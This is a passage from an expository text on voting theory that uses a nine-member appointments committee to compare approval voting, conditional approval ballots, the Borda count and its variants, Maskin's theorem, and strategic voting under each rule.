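Members can also use their marks to express conditions that they couldn't express in two separate votes. A member who would take Ada at either grade but Ben only at the low one marks Ada-high, Ada-low and Ben-low. One who would take either candidate, but only at the low grade, marks Ada-low and Ben-low, and one who thinks pay should follow experience marks Ada-high and Ben-low. With four pairs, a member can choose among 14 different ballots that can affect the result, compared with four possible combinations of choices in the two separate votes.

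### Counting the nine members

Each of the nine members can sincerely mark one, two or three pairs, and the result depends on which they choose.

| Sincere ballots | Ada-high | Ada-low | Ben-low | Ben-high | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks one pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Ben-high |
| Everyone marks two | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Ada-low |
| Everyone marks three | 6 | 9 | 9 | 3 | Ada-low and Ben-low tie |
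| Group 3 marks only Ben-low, the others mark two | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Ben-low |
| Group 2 marks both of Ada's pairs, the others mark one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Ada-high |

Any pair can win, even if every member votes sincerely. Ben-low, the Condorcet winner, wins outright only when members mark different numbers of pairs. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, prove more generally that requiring voters to mark a fixed number of options cannot guarantee that the Condorcet winner will win. Under approval, there is always some set of sincere ballots that elects it.

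The four pairs are not equally likely winners, though. If members of the same group all mark the same number of pairs, there are 81 possible patterns. Ada-low wins outright in 28 of them, Ben-low in 25, Ada-high in four and Ben-high in one, and 23 end in ties. Ben-high wins outright only if each of the nine members marks only one pair, and one extra mark from any member creates a tie.

Brams and Sanver give a quick test that can rule out an option *x* as a winner on sincere ballots. A sincere voter who ranks a rival *y* first and *x* last always approves *y* and never *x*. If such voters outnumber those who prefer *x* to *y*, then *x* cannot win.

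Ben-high passes this test because the six members who rank it last have three different favourites. No rival is the favourite of more than two of them, while three members prefer Ben-high to each rival. If group 1 preferred Ada-low to Ada-high, four members would rank Ada-low first and Ben-high last, and Ben-high could no longer win.

### Indeterminate or responsive?

Under plurality, veto or Borda, members' rankings settle the result if everyone votes sincerely. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, criticise approval because the same rankings can produce different results. In their example, six voters rank three candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. C beats each of the others in a two-way vote but comes last under plurality. Under approval, A always gets six votes, B gets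 between five and nine, and C gets between four and 15, depending on how many voters mark a second candidate, so any of the three can win, or all three can tie.

The order A, C, B is impossible in this example because C would need more than five votes and fewer than six, although Saari and Van Newenhizen say that every outcome is possible. Doubling the size of each group fixes this, and their general theorem does not depend on the example.

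They call a voting system completely indeterminate if, for some set of voters' rankings, sincere voting could produce any final order of the options. They prove that, with at least three options, approval is completely indeterminate, as is any other system that lets voters choose how their ranking is scored, including a Borda count that accepts incomplete rankings.

The nine-member committee is a less extreme case. Ben-high always gets three marks and every other pair gets at least two, so if Ben-high comes first or second, at least two of the pairs below it must tie.

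Saari and Van Newenhizen's simplest proof uses an electorate in which every ranking is equally common. Opinion is so evenly balanced there that small changes in the ballots can tip the result in any direction. But they also prove that approval can be completely indeterminate when there is a Condorcet winner, and even when plurality puts all the options in the same order as the two-way majority votes. These cases remain indeterminate after small changes in the share of voters with each ranking. The theorems do not show how often such cases would occur in practice.

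Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, reply that this indeterminacy is a virtue because it lets the strength of voters' preferences affect the result. Brams and Sanver add that a ranking does not show whether a voter would accept only their first choice or anything but their last. They think this information matters more than whether the winner is the Condorcet or Borda winner.

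Group 3 illustrates what defenders of approval have in mind. Its two members rank Ben-low first and Ada-low second. Suppose everyone else marks two pairs. If the two members think Ada-low is nearly as good as Ben-low, they mark both, and Ada-low wins 6–5. If they think Ada-low is a poor substitute, they mark only Ben-low, which wins with five marks. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so Borda would give the same result in both.

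A mark is a crude measure of how strongly a member feels. A member who badly wants Ada-low and a member who can barely tolerate it each add one to its total. Members may also mark few pairs because they have high standards in general, or because they are guessing how their colleagues will vote. The case for approval is much stronger if members agree on what a mark means.

### Where to draw the line

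Two members with the same ranking can have good reasons to mark different numbers of pairs. Both members of group 1 rank the pairs in the order Ada-high, Ada-low, Ben-low, Ben-high. Suppose one would rather advertise again than appoint Ben, and marks only Ada's two pairs. The other remembers an earlier search that failed and marks Ben-low as well. The two disagree about how bad it would be to leave the post empty.

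Members may understand "acceptable" differently. One may mark every pair that seems better than average for the list, while another may mark only those they would be pleased with. Approval voting adds up these marks as if they meant the same thing.

The chair can reduce this problem by asking the members to mark every pair they would rather have than an empty post. A pair's total is then the number of votes it would get against leaving the post empty. If Ben-high won with three marks, it would lose a final vote against the empty post 6–3. Ada-high, with four marks, would lose 5–4. Ben-low, with five marks, and Ada-low, with six, would both win that vote. Across the 81 patterns, Ben-high never has majority support, and Ada-high wins outright with a majority in only three.

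Suppose, as in the earlier example of an empty post, that groups 1, 2 and 3 would accept anything except Ben-high, and group 4 would accept Ben at either grade but not Ada. Ben-low then wins with nine marks, while Ada-high and Ada-low get six each and Ben-high gets three.

This question does not help if all nine members would take any of the four pairs over a vacancy, because they would mark every pair and all four would tie. The chair would then need to ask a more demanding question, such as which appointments members expect to still be happy with in two years. That is harder to answer consistently, but everyone would be trying to answer the same question.

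### When members see only two classes of pair

The dispute about indeterminacy disappears if every member divides the pairs into acceptable and unacceptable and has no preferences within either class. Economists call these dichotomous preferences. Brams and Fishburn prove that approval is the only single-round rule based on unranked ballots that is strategyproof for all dichotomous preferences.

Whatever their colleagues do, each member has one best ballot, which marks every acceptable pair and no others. Any other ballot can only help an unacceptable pair or hurt an acceptable one.

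With these preferences, approval also agrees with majority rule. A member who marks both or neither of two pairs is indifferent between them, so only members who mark exactly one have a preference. The difference between the pairs' approval totals therefore equals the margin in a majority vote between them. A pair with more marks than any other must be the Condorcet winner.

Plurality can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even in this easy case. In an example adapted from Brams and Fishburn, one of nine members accepts only Ada-low, four accept only Ben-low, and four accept Ada at either grade. Under approval, Ada-low wins with five marks, and Ben-low and Ada-high get four each. Under plurality, the four members who accept both of Ada's pairs can each vote for only one. If they split evenly, Ben-low wins with four votes to Ada-low's three.

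Saari and Van Newenhizen regard the assumption of dichotomous preferences as controversial, and it seems unrealistic for most appointments. It might fit a committee whose members care only whether an appointment meets a fixed requirement, such as staying within the budget, but it does not fit the nine members here, who each rank all four pairs without ties.

Approval is no longer strategyproof when a member sorts the pairs into three classes instead of two. A member who thinks some pairs good, some tolerable and some bad has to decide whether to mark the tolerable ones, and the best choice may depend on how the others vote. Brams and Fishburn show that such a member still never has a reason to mark one pair while leaving out a better one. With four or more classes, a member can have a reason to do so.

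### Conditional ballots for long lists

With three candidates and five grades, an approval ballot has 15 boxes. A member could instead list the candidates they accept and the grades they would accept for each one. In 2016 Barrot and Lang proposed ballots of this kind, called conditional approval ballots, for any group of linked questions. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos (2022) explain how to count them in *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting*. For each possible result, the chair takes each question in turn and gives the result a point for every member who approves of its answer, given its answers to any other questions on which that member's view depends. The result with the most points wins.

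Suppose the third candidate is Cara and the grades run from 1 to 5. One member writes:

- Candidates: Ada or Ben.
- If Ada: grade 3, 4 or 5.
- If Ben: grade 1 or 2.
- If Cara: grade 1.

This ballot gives the 15 pairs the following points.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

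Ada at grade 4 earns two points because the member approves of both Ada and that grade for her. Cara at grade 1 earns one point because the member does not want Cara but thinks grade 1 would be right for her. An ordinary approval ballot would give one point to each of the five pairs that earn two points here and none to the rest.

The points for half-acceptable pairs can change the winner. Suppose the nine members of the original committee each fully accept only their favourite pair, but also write down what they would want if the other question went against them:

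- Group 1 wants Ada, with the high grade for Ada and the low grade for Ben.
- Group 2 wants Ada, and the low grade for either candidate.
- Group 3 wants the low grade, with Ben at the low grade and Ada at the high one.
- Group 4 wants Ben, with the high grade for Ben and the low grade for Ada.

Ada-low and Ben-low tie with 11 points each, followed by Ada-high with eight and Ben-high with six. Ben-high comes last because the six members outside group 4 dislike both Ben and the high pay grade. It would have won on ordinary approval ballots with one mark each.

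The result also depends on what members write about candidates they do not want. If group 1 leaves Ben's grade blank, Ben-low loses two points and Ada-low wins 11–9. Group 1 prefers Ada-low, so its members gain by doing this. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos note that the conditional count can reward misreporting in a way that approval votes on independent questions do not.

A committee can keep the convenient form but count it differently. The chair can treat each member's lines as shorthand for marks in the 15 boxes and count them as ordinary approvals. The ballot above would then give one mark to Ada at grade 4 and none to Cara at grade 1.

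Counting conditional ballots is easy with only two questions, because the chair can work out the total for each of the 15 pairs. It is much harder with more questions, since 20 yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers. Barrot and Lang showed that finding the winner is NP-hard even if each answer depends on at most one other, so no known method is fast in every case.

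Some cases with many questions can still be solved quickly. Markakis and Papasotiropoulos give a fast method for cases where the links between questions form a network that is close to a tree, with few loops. Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule*, give another for yes-or-no questions where members' conditions link only projects they want approved together or rejected together. For example, a voter might want a new park only if the town also builds footpaths around it.

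### Deriving approval without assuming approval ballots

Theoretical arguments for approval usually begin by assuming that voters submit approval ballots, which makes it difficult to compare the rule with Borda. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, avoid this by allowing a ballot to be anything, including a ranking or a set of scores. They begin with three conditions:

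- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters choose some of the same winners, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.
- Unbiasedness: the rule treats all options alike and all voters alike.
- No single voter overrides: adding one voter never replaces all the previous winners.

They prove that a rule meets all three conditions only if it turns each ballot into a set of endorsed options and elects the option with the most endorsements. Plurality, veto and approval all do this.

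Two more conditions leave only approval. First, every ballot must have another that cancels it, so that the two together produce a tie between all the options. Plurality fails because two voters who each name one pair cannot make four pairs tie. Second, a voter who can endorse several options must also be able to endorse any smaller selection of them. Veto fails because it lets a voter endorse three of the four pairs but never just two.

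Borda meets every condition except "no single voter overrides". In the nine-member committee, Ada-low leads Ben-low by 17 points to 16 under Borda. A tenth member who ranks the pairs Ben-low, Ben-high, Ada-low, Ada-high would make Ben-low the winner by 19 to 18. Under approval, one new ballot can tie a one-mark lead but cannot reverse it. If Ada-low leads by 6 to 5 and the tenth member marks only Ben-low, the result is 6 to 6.

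The argument for approval over Borda therefore rests on this one condition, which is not obviously a good reason to give up rankings. Under Borda, Ben-low moves two points closer to Ada-low because the tenth member ranks Ben-low two places higher. A committee that considers those two places useful information has little reason to object when the winner changes.

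## Borda: ranking all the pairs

Under the Borda rule, the nine members rank all four pairs, and the places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Pair | Group 1 (2 members) | Group 2 (2 members) | Group 3 (2 members) | Group 4 (3 members) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-low | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Ben-low | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Ada-high | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben-high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

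Ada-low wins by one point, although Ben-low is the Condorcet winner.

The chair could get the same totals from the two-way majority votes. A member who ranks a pair first would vote for it in all three of its contests, a member who ranks it second would vote for it in two, and so on. A pair's Borda total is therefore the number of votes it gets across its three contests. Ada-low gets 7 votes against Ada-high, 6 against Ben-high and 4 against Ben-low, for a total of 17. Ben-low gets 6 against Ben-high and 5 against each of Ada's pairs, for a total of 16. Ada-low has the higher total even though it loses to Ben-low by one vote, because it beats Ada-high by five votes and Ben-low beats each of Ada's pairs by only one.

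With *n* members and *m* pairs, the average total is *n*(*m* − 1)/2, which here is 13.5. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so its total is above average and it cannot come last. A Condorcet loser's total is below average, so it cannot win. Ben-high, which won the separate votes, is a Condorcet loser, so it could not have won under Borda.

### Why Ada-low overtakes Ben-low

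The five members who prefer Ben-low to Ada-low all rank it immediately above Ada-low, which gives Ben-low a five-point advantage. The two members of group 1 rank Ada-low immediately above Ben-low, so each gives Ada-low a one-point advantage. The two members of group 2 rank Ada-high between Ada-low and Ben-low, so each gives Ada-low a two-point advantage. Ada-low therefore gains six points from its four supporters and wins.

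Suppose group 2 moved Ada-high down one place and ranked the pairs Ada-low, Ben-low, Ada-high, Ben-high. Nobody would have changed which of Ada-low and Ben-low they prefer, but Ben-low would win 18–17.

The result does not depend on the equal steps in Borda's scale. If the four places earn *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and 0 points, Ada-low leads Ben-low by *s*₂ − *s*₃. Ada-low is therefore ahead of Ben-low under every positional scoring rule that gives second place more points than third. Plurality and veto give those two places the same points, so the pairs tie. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) describes a scale used in Nauru, where a first place earns 1 point, a second ½, a third ⅓ and a fourth ¼. On that scale, Ada-low would win with 5 points to Ben-low's 4.8.

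### Gaps as evidence of strong preferences

Maskin rejects voting rules under which people state how strongly they feel, but he argues that an ordinary ranking contains some evidence of how strongly they feel. In his example, 45 per cent of voters rank three options *x*, *z*, *y* and 55 per cent rank them *y*, *x*, *z*. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, 100 such voters give *x* 145 points and *y* 110. If the first group instead ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, then *x* still has 145 points but *y* wins with 155, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

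The independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids such a change. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, because a voter who places *z* between *x* and *y* probably sees a larger difference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

He argues from the position of an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options. Suppose a voter values them at 10, 6 and 1, and the observer thinks every matching of values to options is equally likely. If *z* is in the middle, *x* and *y* have the values 10 and 1, a difference of 9. The difference is 4 if *z* is last and 5 if *z* is first. Whatever the three values are, the highest and lowest are further apart than either is from the middle one, so the expected difference between *x* and *y* is larger when *z* is in between.

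This relies on an assumption Maskin calls exchangeability. The observer cannot infer from it whether the step from first to second place is larger than the step from second to third. Borda's equal steps would be right on average if, for instance, each value were an independent random number, with all numbers between 0 and 10 equally likely.

### Maskin's theorem

Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one, modified independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns two sets of ballots. If each voter ranks options *x* and *y* in the same order in both sets, with the same number of other options between them, then the group's ranking of *x* and *y* must also be the same in both.

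Borda meets this condition, because the points a voter adds to the difference between *x* and *y* depend only on their order and the number of options between them. Plurality fails it, as Maskin shows with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In the example, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump. If the last group moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win. No voter places Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the move, so the modified condition forbids this change of winner.

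The condition therefore prevents vote-splitting, but a committee can still change a Borda result by adding a pair that some members rank between the leaders.

Maskin's theorem says that Borda is the only continuous method of ranking options that satisfies the modified condition and five others:

- It works for every combination of rankings.
- It satisfies anonymity.
- It satisfies neutrality.
- It satisfies positive responsiveness.
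- It satisfies ranking consistency: if several separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking, without ties, the option at the top also comes first when the groups vote together.

Continuity means, roughly, that the group's preference between two options cannot reverse without passing through a tie.

The three-member committee whose majorities form a cycle shows where Borda's points come from. Members 1 and 3 each rank Ada-high one place above Ben-low, while member 2 ranks Ben-low two places above Ada-high. Renaming Ada-high as Ben-low, Ben-low as Ada-low and Ada-low as Ada-high produces the same three ballots, cast by different members. A neutral and anonymous rule that put Ada-high ahead of Ben-low would therefore also have to put Ben-low ahead of Ada-low and, after a second renaming, Ada-low ahead of Ada-high. No ranking can do all three. The same argument shows that Ben-low cannot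 be ahead of Ada-high, so the two must tie. Two one-place gaps therefore balance one two-place gap, as they do under Borda.

(This also means that Borda does not settle that committee's cycle. The three pairs tie with six points each.)

Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters, so it may not apply to nine people. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend the theorem to a finite number of voters by adding the condition that small changes in preferences should not change the result too much.

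The number of options also matters. For three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that are far from Borda but satisfy the modified condition, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Maskin needs ranking consistency to exclude such rules. For four or more options and a finite electorate, Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that only three rules satisfy the modified condition, anonymity and neutrality: Borda, Borda in reverse, and a tie every time. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences leaves only Borda.

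That result covers nine members and four pairs, but only for rules that rank all the options. A committee making one appointment needs only a winner, and Maskin leaves open whether a similar theorem holds in general for rules that choose only a winner.

### Do the gaps mean the same thing for pairs?

The theorem shows that a committee that accepts the modified condition should use Borda. The case for accepting the condition depends on whether the number of pairs a member ranks between two others is good evidence of how strongly the member prefers one of those two to the other.

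For group 2, it is fairly good evidence. The group's members want the low grade but would rather have Ada at the high grade than Ben at the low one, so getting Ada matters more to them than getting the grade they want.

But groups 1 and 4 are just as firm about the candidate. Group 1 would rather have Ada at the grade it considers wrong than Ben at the right one, and group 4 feels the same way about Ben. Both groups rank Ada-low and Ben-low next to each other, so Borda counts only one step between them. A one-point win is therefore weak evidence that Ada-low's supporters feel more strongly than Ben-low's.

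The number of steps between two pairs can misrepresent how strongly a member prefers one to the other. Suppose a member of group 1 values Ada-high at 10, Ada-low at 9, Ben-low at 1 and Ben-high at 0. A member of group 2 values Ada-low at 10, Ada-high at 9, Ben-low at 8 and Ben-high at 0. The first member values Ada-low 8 points above Ben-low and the second only 2 points above, yet Borda counts one step for the first member and two for the second.

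The gaps also depend on how many grades the committee lists. Suppose it adds a middle grade for both candidates. Groups 1 and 2 still rank all of Ada's pairs above all of Ben's, and everybody places Ada-middle between Ada-low and Ada-high. Groups 3 and 4 still rank Ben-low immediately above Ada-low. Group 2 now has two pairs between Ada-low and Ben-low instead of one, and Ada-low's lead grows from one point to three (30–27), although nobody's feelings have changed.

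Exchangeability is doubtful here as well. An observer who knows that Ada-high and Ada-low involve the same person would expect most members to value them similarly, but would not expect this of Ada-high and Ben-low.

Maskin replies that a society may choose its voting rule long before it knows what the options will be, so it has no reason to treat some options differently from others. A committee could likewise adopt Borda for all its future appointments before it knows who will apply. But it would already know that the list will contain the same candidate at several grades, so the reply is less convincing for candidate-grade pairs than for unrelated options.

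*Voting with Preference Intensities* (2023) considers a more direct method, in which voters put a special sign in their ranking wherever their preference drops sharply, and studies how a voting rule should use the signs. A member of group 1 could put the sign between Ada-low and Ben-low. The committee would then have to decide how many points a sharp drop is worth, and members would have a reason to exaggerate.

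### How large a majority needs to be

Under Borda, a pair can lose even if most members rank it first. Suppose a share *q* of the members rank *x* first. Each of them puts *x* at least one point ahead of any rival. Each of the others can put a rival at most *m* − 1 points ahead of *x*, by ranking the rival first and *x* last. So *x* is certain to win if

*q* > (1 − *q*)(*m* − 1), which simplifies to *q* > (*m* − 1)/*m*.

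No lower threshold is enough in general. If *x*'s supporters all rank the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and *x* last, the two sides of the inequality are exactly the points that *x* and the rival gain on each other.

With four pairs, the threshold is 3/4, so seven of the nine members can be sure of getting their shared favourite, but six cannot. If six rank Ada-low first and Ben-low second, and the other three rank Ben-low first and Ada-low last, Ben-low wins 21–18. With 12 pairs, the threshold is 11/12, so all nine members must share a favourite to be sure of getting it. If eight rank Ada-low first and Ben-low second, the ninth can make Ben-low win 91–88 by ranking it first and Ada-low last.

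Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, extend this calculation to groups that agree on their top *k* pairs but not on the order. One of those pairs is certain to win if the group's share of the members exceeds (2*m* − *k* − 1)/(2*m*). For members who want Ada at either grade, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 5/8, so six members out of nine are enough. When *k* is *m* − 1, the group agrees only on which pair is worst, and a bare majority is enough to exclude it.

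For nine members and four pairs, this is how many must agree to be sure of each result, assuming that they vote sincerely and however the others vote:

| Rule | Their shared favourite wins | One of their top two pairs wins | Their shared last choice loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Borda | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Proportional veto core | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Veto | Not even 9 | Not even 9 | 3 |

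Borda thus makes it harder than plurality for a majority to impose its favourite, but easier for it to block a pair it dislikes.

Some theorists see this as a way to protect minorities. In *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, Baharad and Nitzan (2002) show that scoring rules, unlike a higher threshold, can limit a majority's power without favouring the status quo. But in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach* (Baharad and Nitzan, 2010), they acknowledge that this protection weakens the majority principle.

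The protection is easier to justify when the list is short. With four pairs, it seems reasonable that a six-member majority might have to accept its second choice when the other three members rank its favourite last. But with 12 pairs, one person can overrule eight, which is hard to defend, especially since that person might rank the favourite last without thinking it is the worst.

These are worst cases, and they seem to be uncommon in public elections. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of Borda to the ballots from 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023, and found that a candidate with a majority of first places rarely or never lost, depending on the version. This is limited reassurance for a small committee, where one unusual ballot can make a large difference.

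### Combining Borda with majority rule

Under Black's rule, named after Duncan Black, a committee elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The original nine members elect Ben-low under this rule. In the altered committee, where one member of group 4 changes their ranking and creates a cycle, the Borda scores are 16 for Ada-low, 15 for Ben-low, 14 for Ada-high and 9 for Ben-high, so Ada-low wins.

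Kondratev and Nesterov recommend Black's rule to societies that care about minorities. But the rule gives minorities only limited protection, because a pair that five of the nine members rank first is always the Condorcet winner, which Black's rule must choose.

Another approach is to use Borda repeatedly, removing weak options and recounting each time. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study three such methods:

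- The Baldwin rule removes the option with the lowest total.
- The Nanson rule removes every option whose total is average or below, unless all the totals are equal.
- The strict Nanson rule removes only options below the average.

All three always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, because its total is above average in every round. For the original nine members, the Nanson rule first removes Ada-high and Ben-high, whose totals are below the average of 13.5. Ben-low then beats Ada-low 5–4. With Ada-high gone, group 2 no longer ranks anything between the two remaining pairs, so Ada-low loses its extra points.

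The methods can disagree when there is a cycle. In the altered committee, all three remove Ben-high first. The recount gives Ada-low 10 points, Ben-low 9 and Ada-high 8, with an average of 9. The Nanson rule removes both Ben-low and Ada-high, so Ada-low wins. The other two remove only Ada-high, and Ben-low then wins 5–4. A committee that uses repeated counts should therefore specify exactly how it will decide which pairs to remove.

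Repeated counting also has a theoretical drawback. Under ordinary Borda, if two separate groups each put *x* ahead of *y*, the combined group does too. Goto and Nakada prove that no method in the family they study always has this property. A practical drawback is complexity, which led to the 1933 repeal of a repeated count used for city elections in Marquette, Michigan.

### The mean and the median

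Borda behaves differently when the options are amounts of money. On an unlimited line, Feld and Grofman's version of Borda, described earlier, adds up the length of line that each voter prefers to an option and elects the option with the smallest total. A voter whose ideal point is a distance *d* from an option prefers every point within *d* of that ideal point, which is a length of 2*d*. The Borda winner is therefore the option with the smallest total distance from the voters' ideal points. This is the median ideal point and so the Condorcet winner.

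With two amounts to decide, the options fill a plane. A voter whose ideal point is a distance *d* from an option prefers everything inside a circle of area π*d*² around their ideal point to that option. The Borda winner minimises the sum of the squared distances, so it is the mean of the ideal points. Distant voters have more influence than they do on a line, because doubling the distance quadruples the area.

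Suppose three members want to set a salary, and their ideals are £40,000, £44,000 and £60,000. If the salary is the only question, Borda chooses the median:

| Salary | Distances from the three ideals (£1,000s) | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| £44,000 | 4, 0, 16 | 20 | 272 |
| £48,000 | 8, 4, 12 | 24 | 224 |

Now suppose they also have to set a research budget, and all three want £10,000. If every combination of salary and budget is available, and a £1,000 difference matters equally in each, Borda chooses a salary of £48,000, the mean. Adding a question on which everyone agrees has raised the salary by £4,000.

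As with the two budgets discussed earlier, choosing the mean gives members a reason to exaggerate.

This model suits a pay scale better than a list of candidates, because candidates have no natural order and there is nothing halfway between two of them. But a pay scale has a top, a bottom and a limited number of steps, so the result is only approximate for pay grades.

The model fits the nine members badly because they do not rank pairs by distance. If Ada is at 0 and Ben at 1 on one axis, and the low grade is at 0 and the high grade at 1 on the other, the mean of the members' favourite pairs is 5/9 on both axes. Ben-high is the pair nearest this mean but comes last under Borda, while Ada-low is the furthest and wins. Group 1, for example, ranks Ben-high last, although Ben-low is the pair furthest from its favourite, Ada-high.

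### Long lists and incomplete rankings

Ranking four pairs is easy, but ranking 12 means settling 66 two-way comparisons. Fox and Bruyns doubt that voters can rank more than about eight candidates without ordering the lower ones arbitrarily. This is a serious problem under Borda, because the difference between ninth and tenth place counts as much as that between first and second.

One solution is to ask members to rank only their favourite few pairs. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) studies how closely such shortened ballots reproduce the results of full rankings. If the nine members rank only two pairs, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and none for the rest, Ada-low still wins, with 14 points to Ben-low's 12. If they rank only one pair, the rule is the same as plurality, and Ben-high wins.

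If members can choose how many pairs to rank, the chair needs a rule for counting incomplete ballots. Fox and Bruyns compare three methods, using a scale that gives the four places 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Suppose both members of group 3 list only Ben-low and everyone else ranks all four pairs.

| Method | Points from a ballot that lists only Ben-low | Ada-low's total | Ben-low's total |
|---|---|---|---|
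| Complete rankings, for comparison | Does not apply | 26 | 25 |
| Untreated: listed pairs earn full points, the rest earn 0 | Ben-low 4, others 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Modified: a ballot listing *k* pairs gives *k* points to the first, *k* − 1 to the second, and so on | Ben-low 1, others 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Averaged: unlisted pairs share the remaining points equally | Ben-low 4, others 2 each | 24 | 25 |

Group 3 gets its favourite under the untreated and averaged methods by leaving the rest of the ballot blank. The modified method removes the incentive to do this, but it gives less weight to members who rank fewer pairs, which may pressure them to invent an order for pairs they know little about. Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged method because every ballot then awards the same total number of points. With only four pairs, the committee can avoid the issue by requiring complete rankings.

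A member who considers two pairs equally good could list them as tied and split their points. But reporting a tie honestly can lead to a worse result for that member. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) gives an example in which three members choose two finalists from three proposals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Member 1 likes *a* and *b* equally and *c* least. If member 1 reports the tie, the finalists are *b* and *c*. If member 1 instead claims to prefer *a* to *b*, the finalists are *a* and *b*, the two proposals this member likes best.

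## How members can gain by voting strategically

A member votes strategically when they claim a preference they don't hold, as the member who hid a tie between two proposals did. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, that no acceptable rule for choosing among four pairs can prevent this completely.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that pick a single winner for every possible combination of rankings, with a fixed way of breaking ties. If at least three options can win, either one member is a dictator or, for some combination of rankings, a member can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers ballots that are not rankings, such as approval ballots. Under approval, a member who ranks four pairs has no single ballot that is best whatever the others do.

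So a committee cannot make honest voting every member's best choice just by changing how it counts votes. It can avoid the theorem by voting between only two pairs or, if all preferences are separable, by holding separate votes. The theorem doesn't show how often members will have a chance to gain by voting strategically, and a member needs to know a good deal about colleagues' ballots to recognize such a chance.

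The rules differ in how many members it takes. Suppose the nine members vote sincerely except for one small group. This is the smallest group that can get an outright win for a pair its members prefer to the sincere result:

| Rule | Sincere result | Smallest group | An example | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Ada-low | 1 | A member of group 3 ranks Ada-low last | Ben-low |
| Veto | Ada-low and Ben-low tie | 1 | A member of group 1 votes against Ben-low | Ada-low |
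| Plurality | Ben-high | 2 | Group 1 votes for Ada-low | Ada-low |
| Approval, two marks each | Ada-low | 2 | Group 3 marks only Ben-low | Ben-low |
| Majority, with Borda to settle a cycle | Ben-low | 2 | Group 1 ranks Ben-low last | Ada-low |

### Borda: compromising and burying

In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski describe how a member can try to change the result under a scoring rule. The member adds up everyone else's points and works out which pair would win if the member voted sincerely. The member then ranks the pairs they prefer to that winner at the top of their ballot, starting with the one that has the most points from the others. All the other pairs go below these, starting with the one that has the fewest points. If any ballot can get the member a better result, this one can.

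A member of group 4 has the true ranking Ben-high, Ben-low, Ada-low, Ada-high. The other eight members give 16 points to Ada-low, 14 to Ben-low, 12 to Ada-high and 6 to Ben-high. Ada-low would win, but this member prefers both of Ben's pairs, so under the recipe the member votes Ben-low, Ben-high, Ada-high, Ada-low.

| Pair | Everyone sincere | One member of group 4 misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-low | 17 | 16 |
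| Ben-low | 16 | 17 |
| Ada-high | 12 | 13 |
| Ben-high | 9 | 8 |

Ben-low now wins 17–16. The member has "compromised" by raising Ben-low above their real favourite, and has "buried" Ada-low by placing it below a pair they like less. Either change alone would produce a tie. Members of group 3 already rank Ben-low first, so one of them can make it win by burying alone. If that member submits the ballot Ben-low, Ada-high, Ben-high, Ada-low, then Ada-low loses two points and Ben-low wins 16–15.

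Ada's supporters can bury Ben-low in return. Suppose everyone who prefers Ada-low to Ben-low ranks Ada-low first and Ben-low last, and everyone who prefers Ben-low does the opposite:

| Group | Members | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-high, Ben-low |
| 3 | 2 | Ben-low, Ada-high, Ben-high, Ada-low |
| 4 | 3 | Ben-low, Ben-high, Ada-high, Ada-low |

Ada-high and Ben-low tie with 15 points, and Ada-low, which wins when everyone votes sincerely, falls to 12. If group 1 buries Ben-low but keeps its real favourite, Ada-high, in first place, Ada-high wins by 17 to 15, although seven of the nine members prefer Ada-low. Ada-high wins largely because both sides used it to fill the middle of their ballots.

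### Veto, plurality and majority

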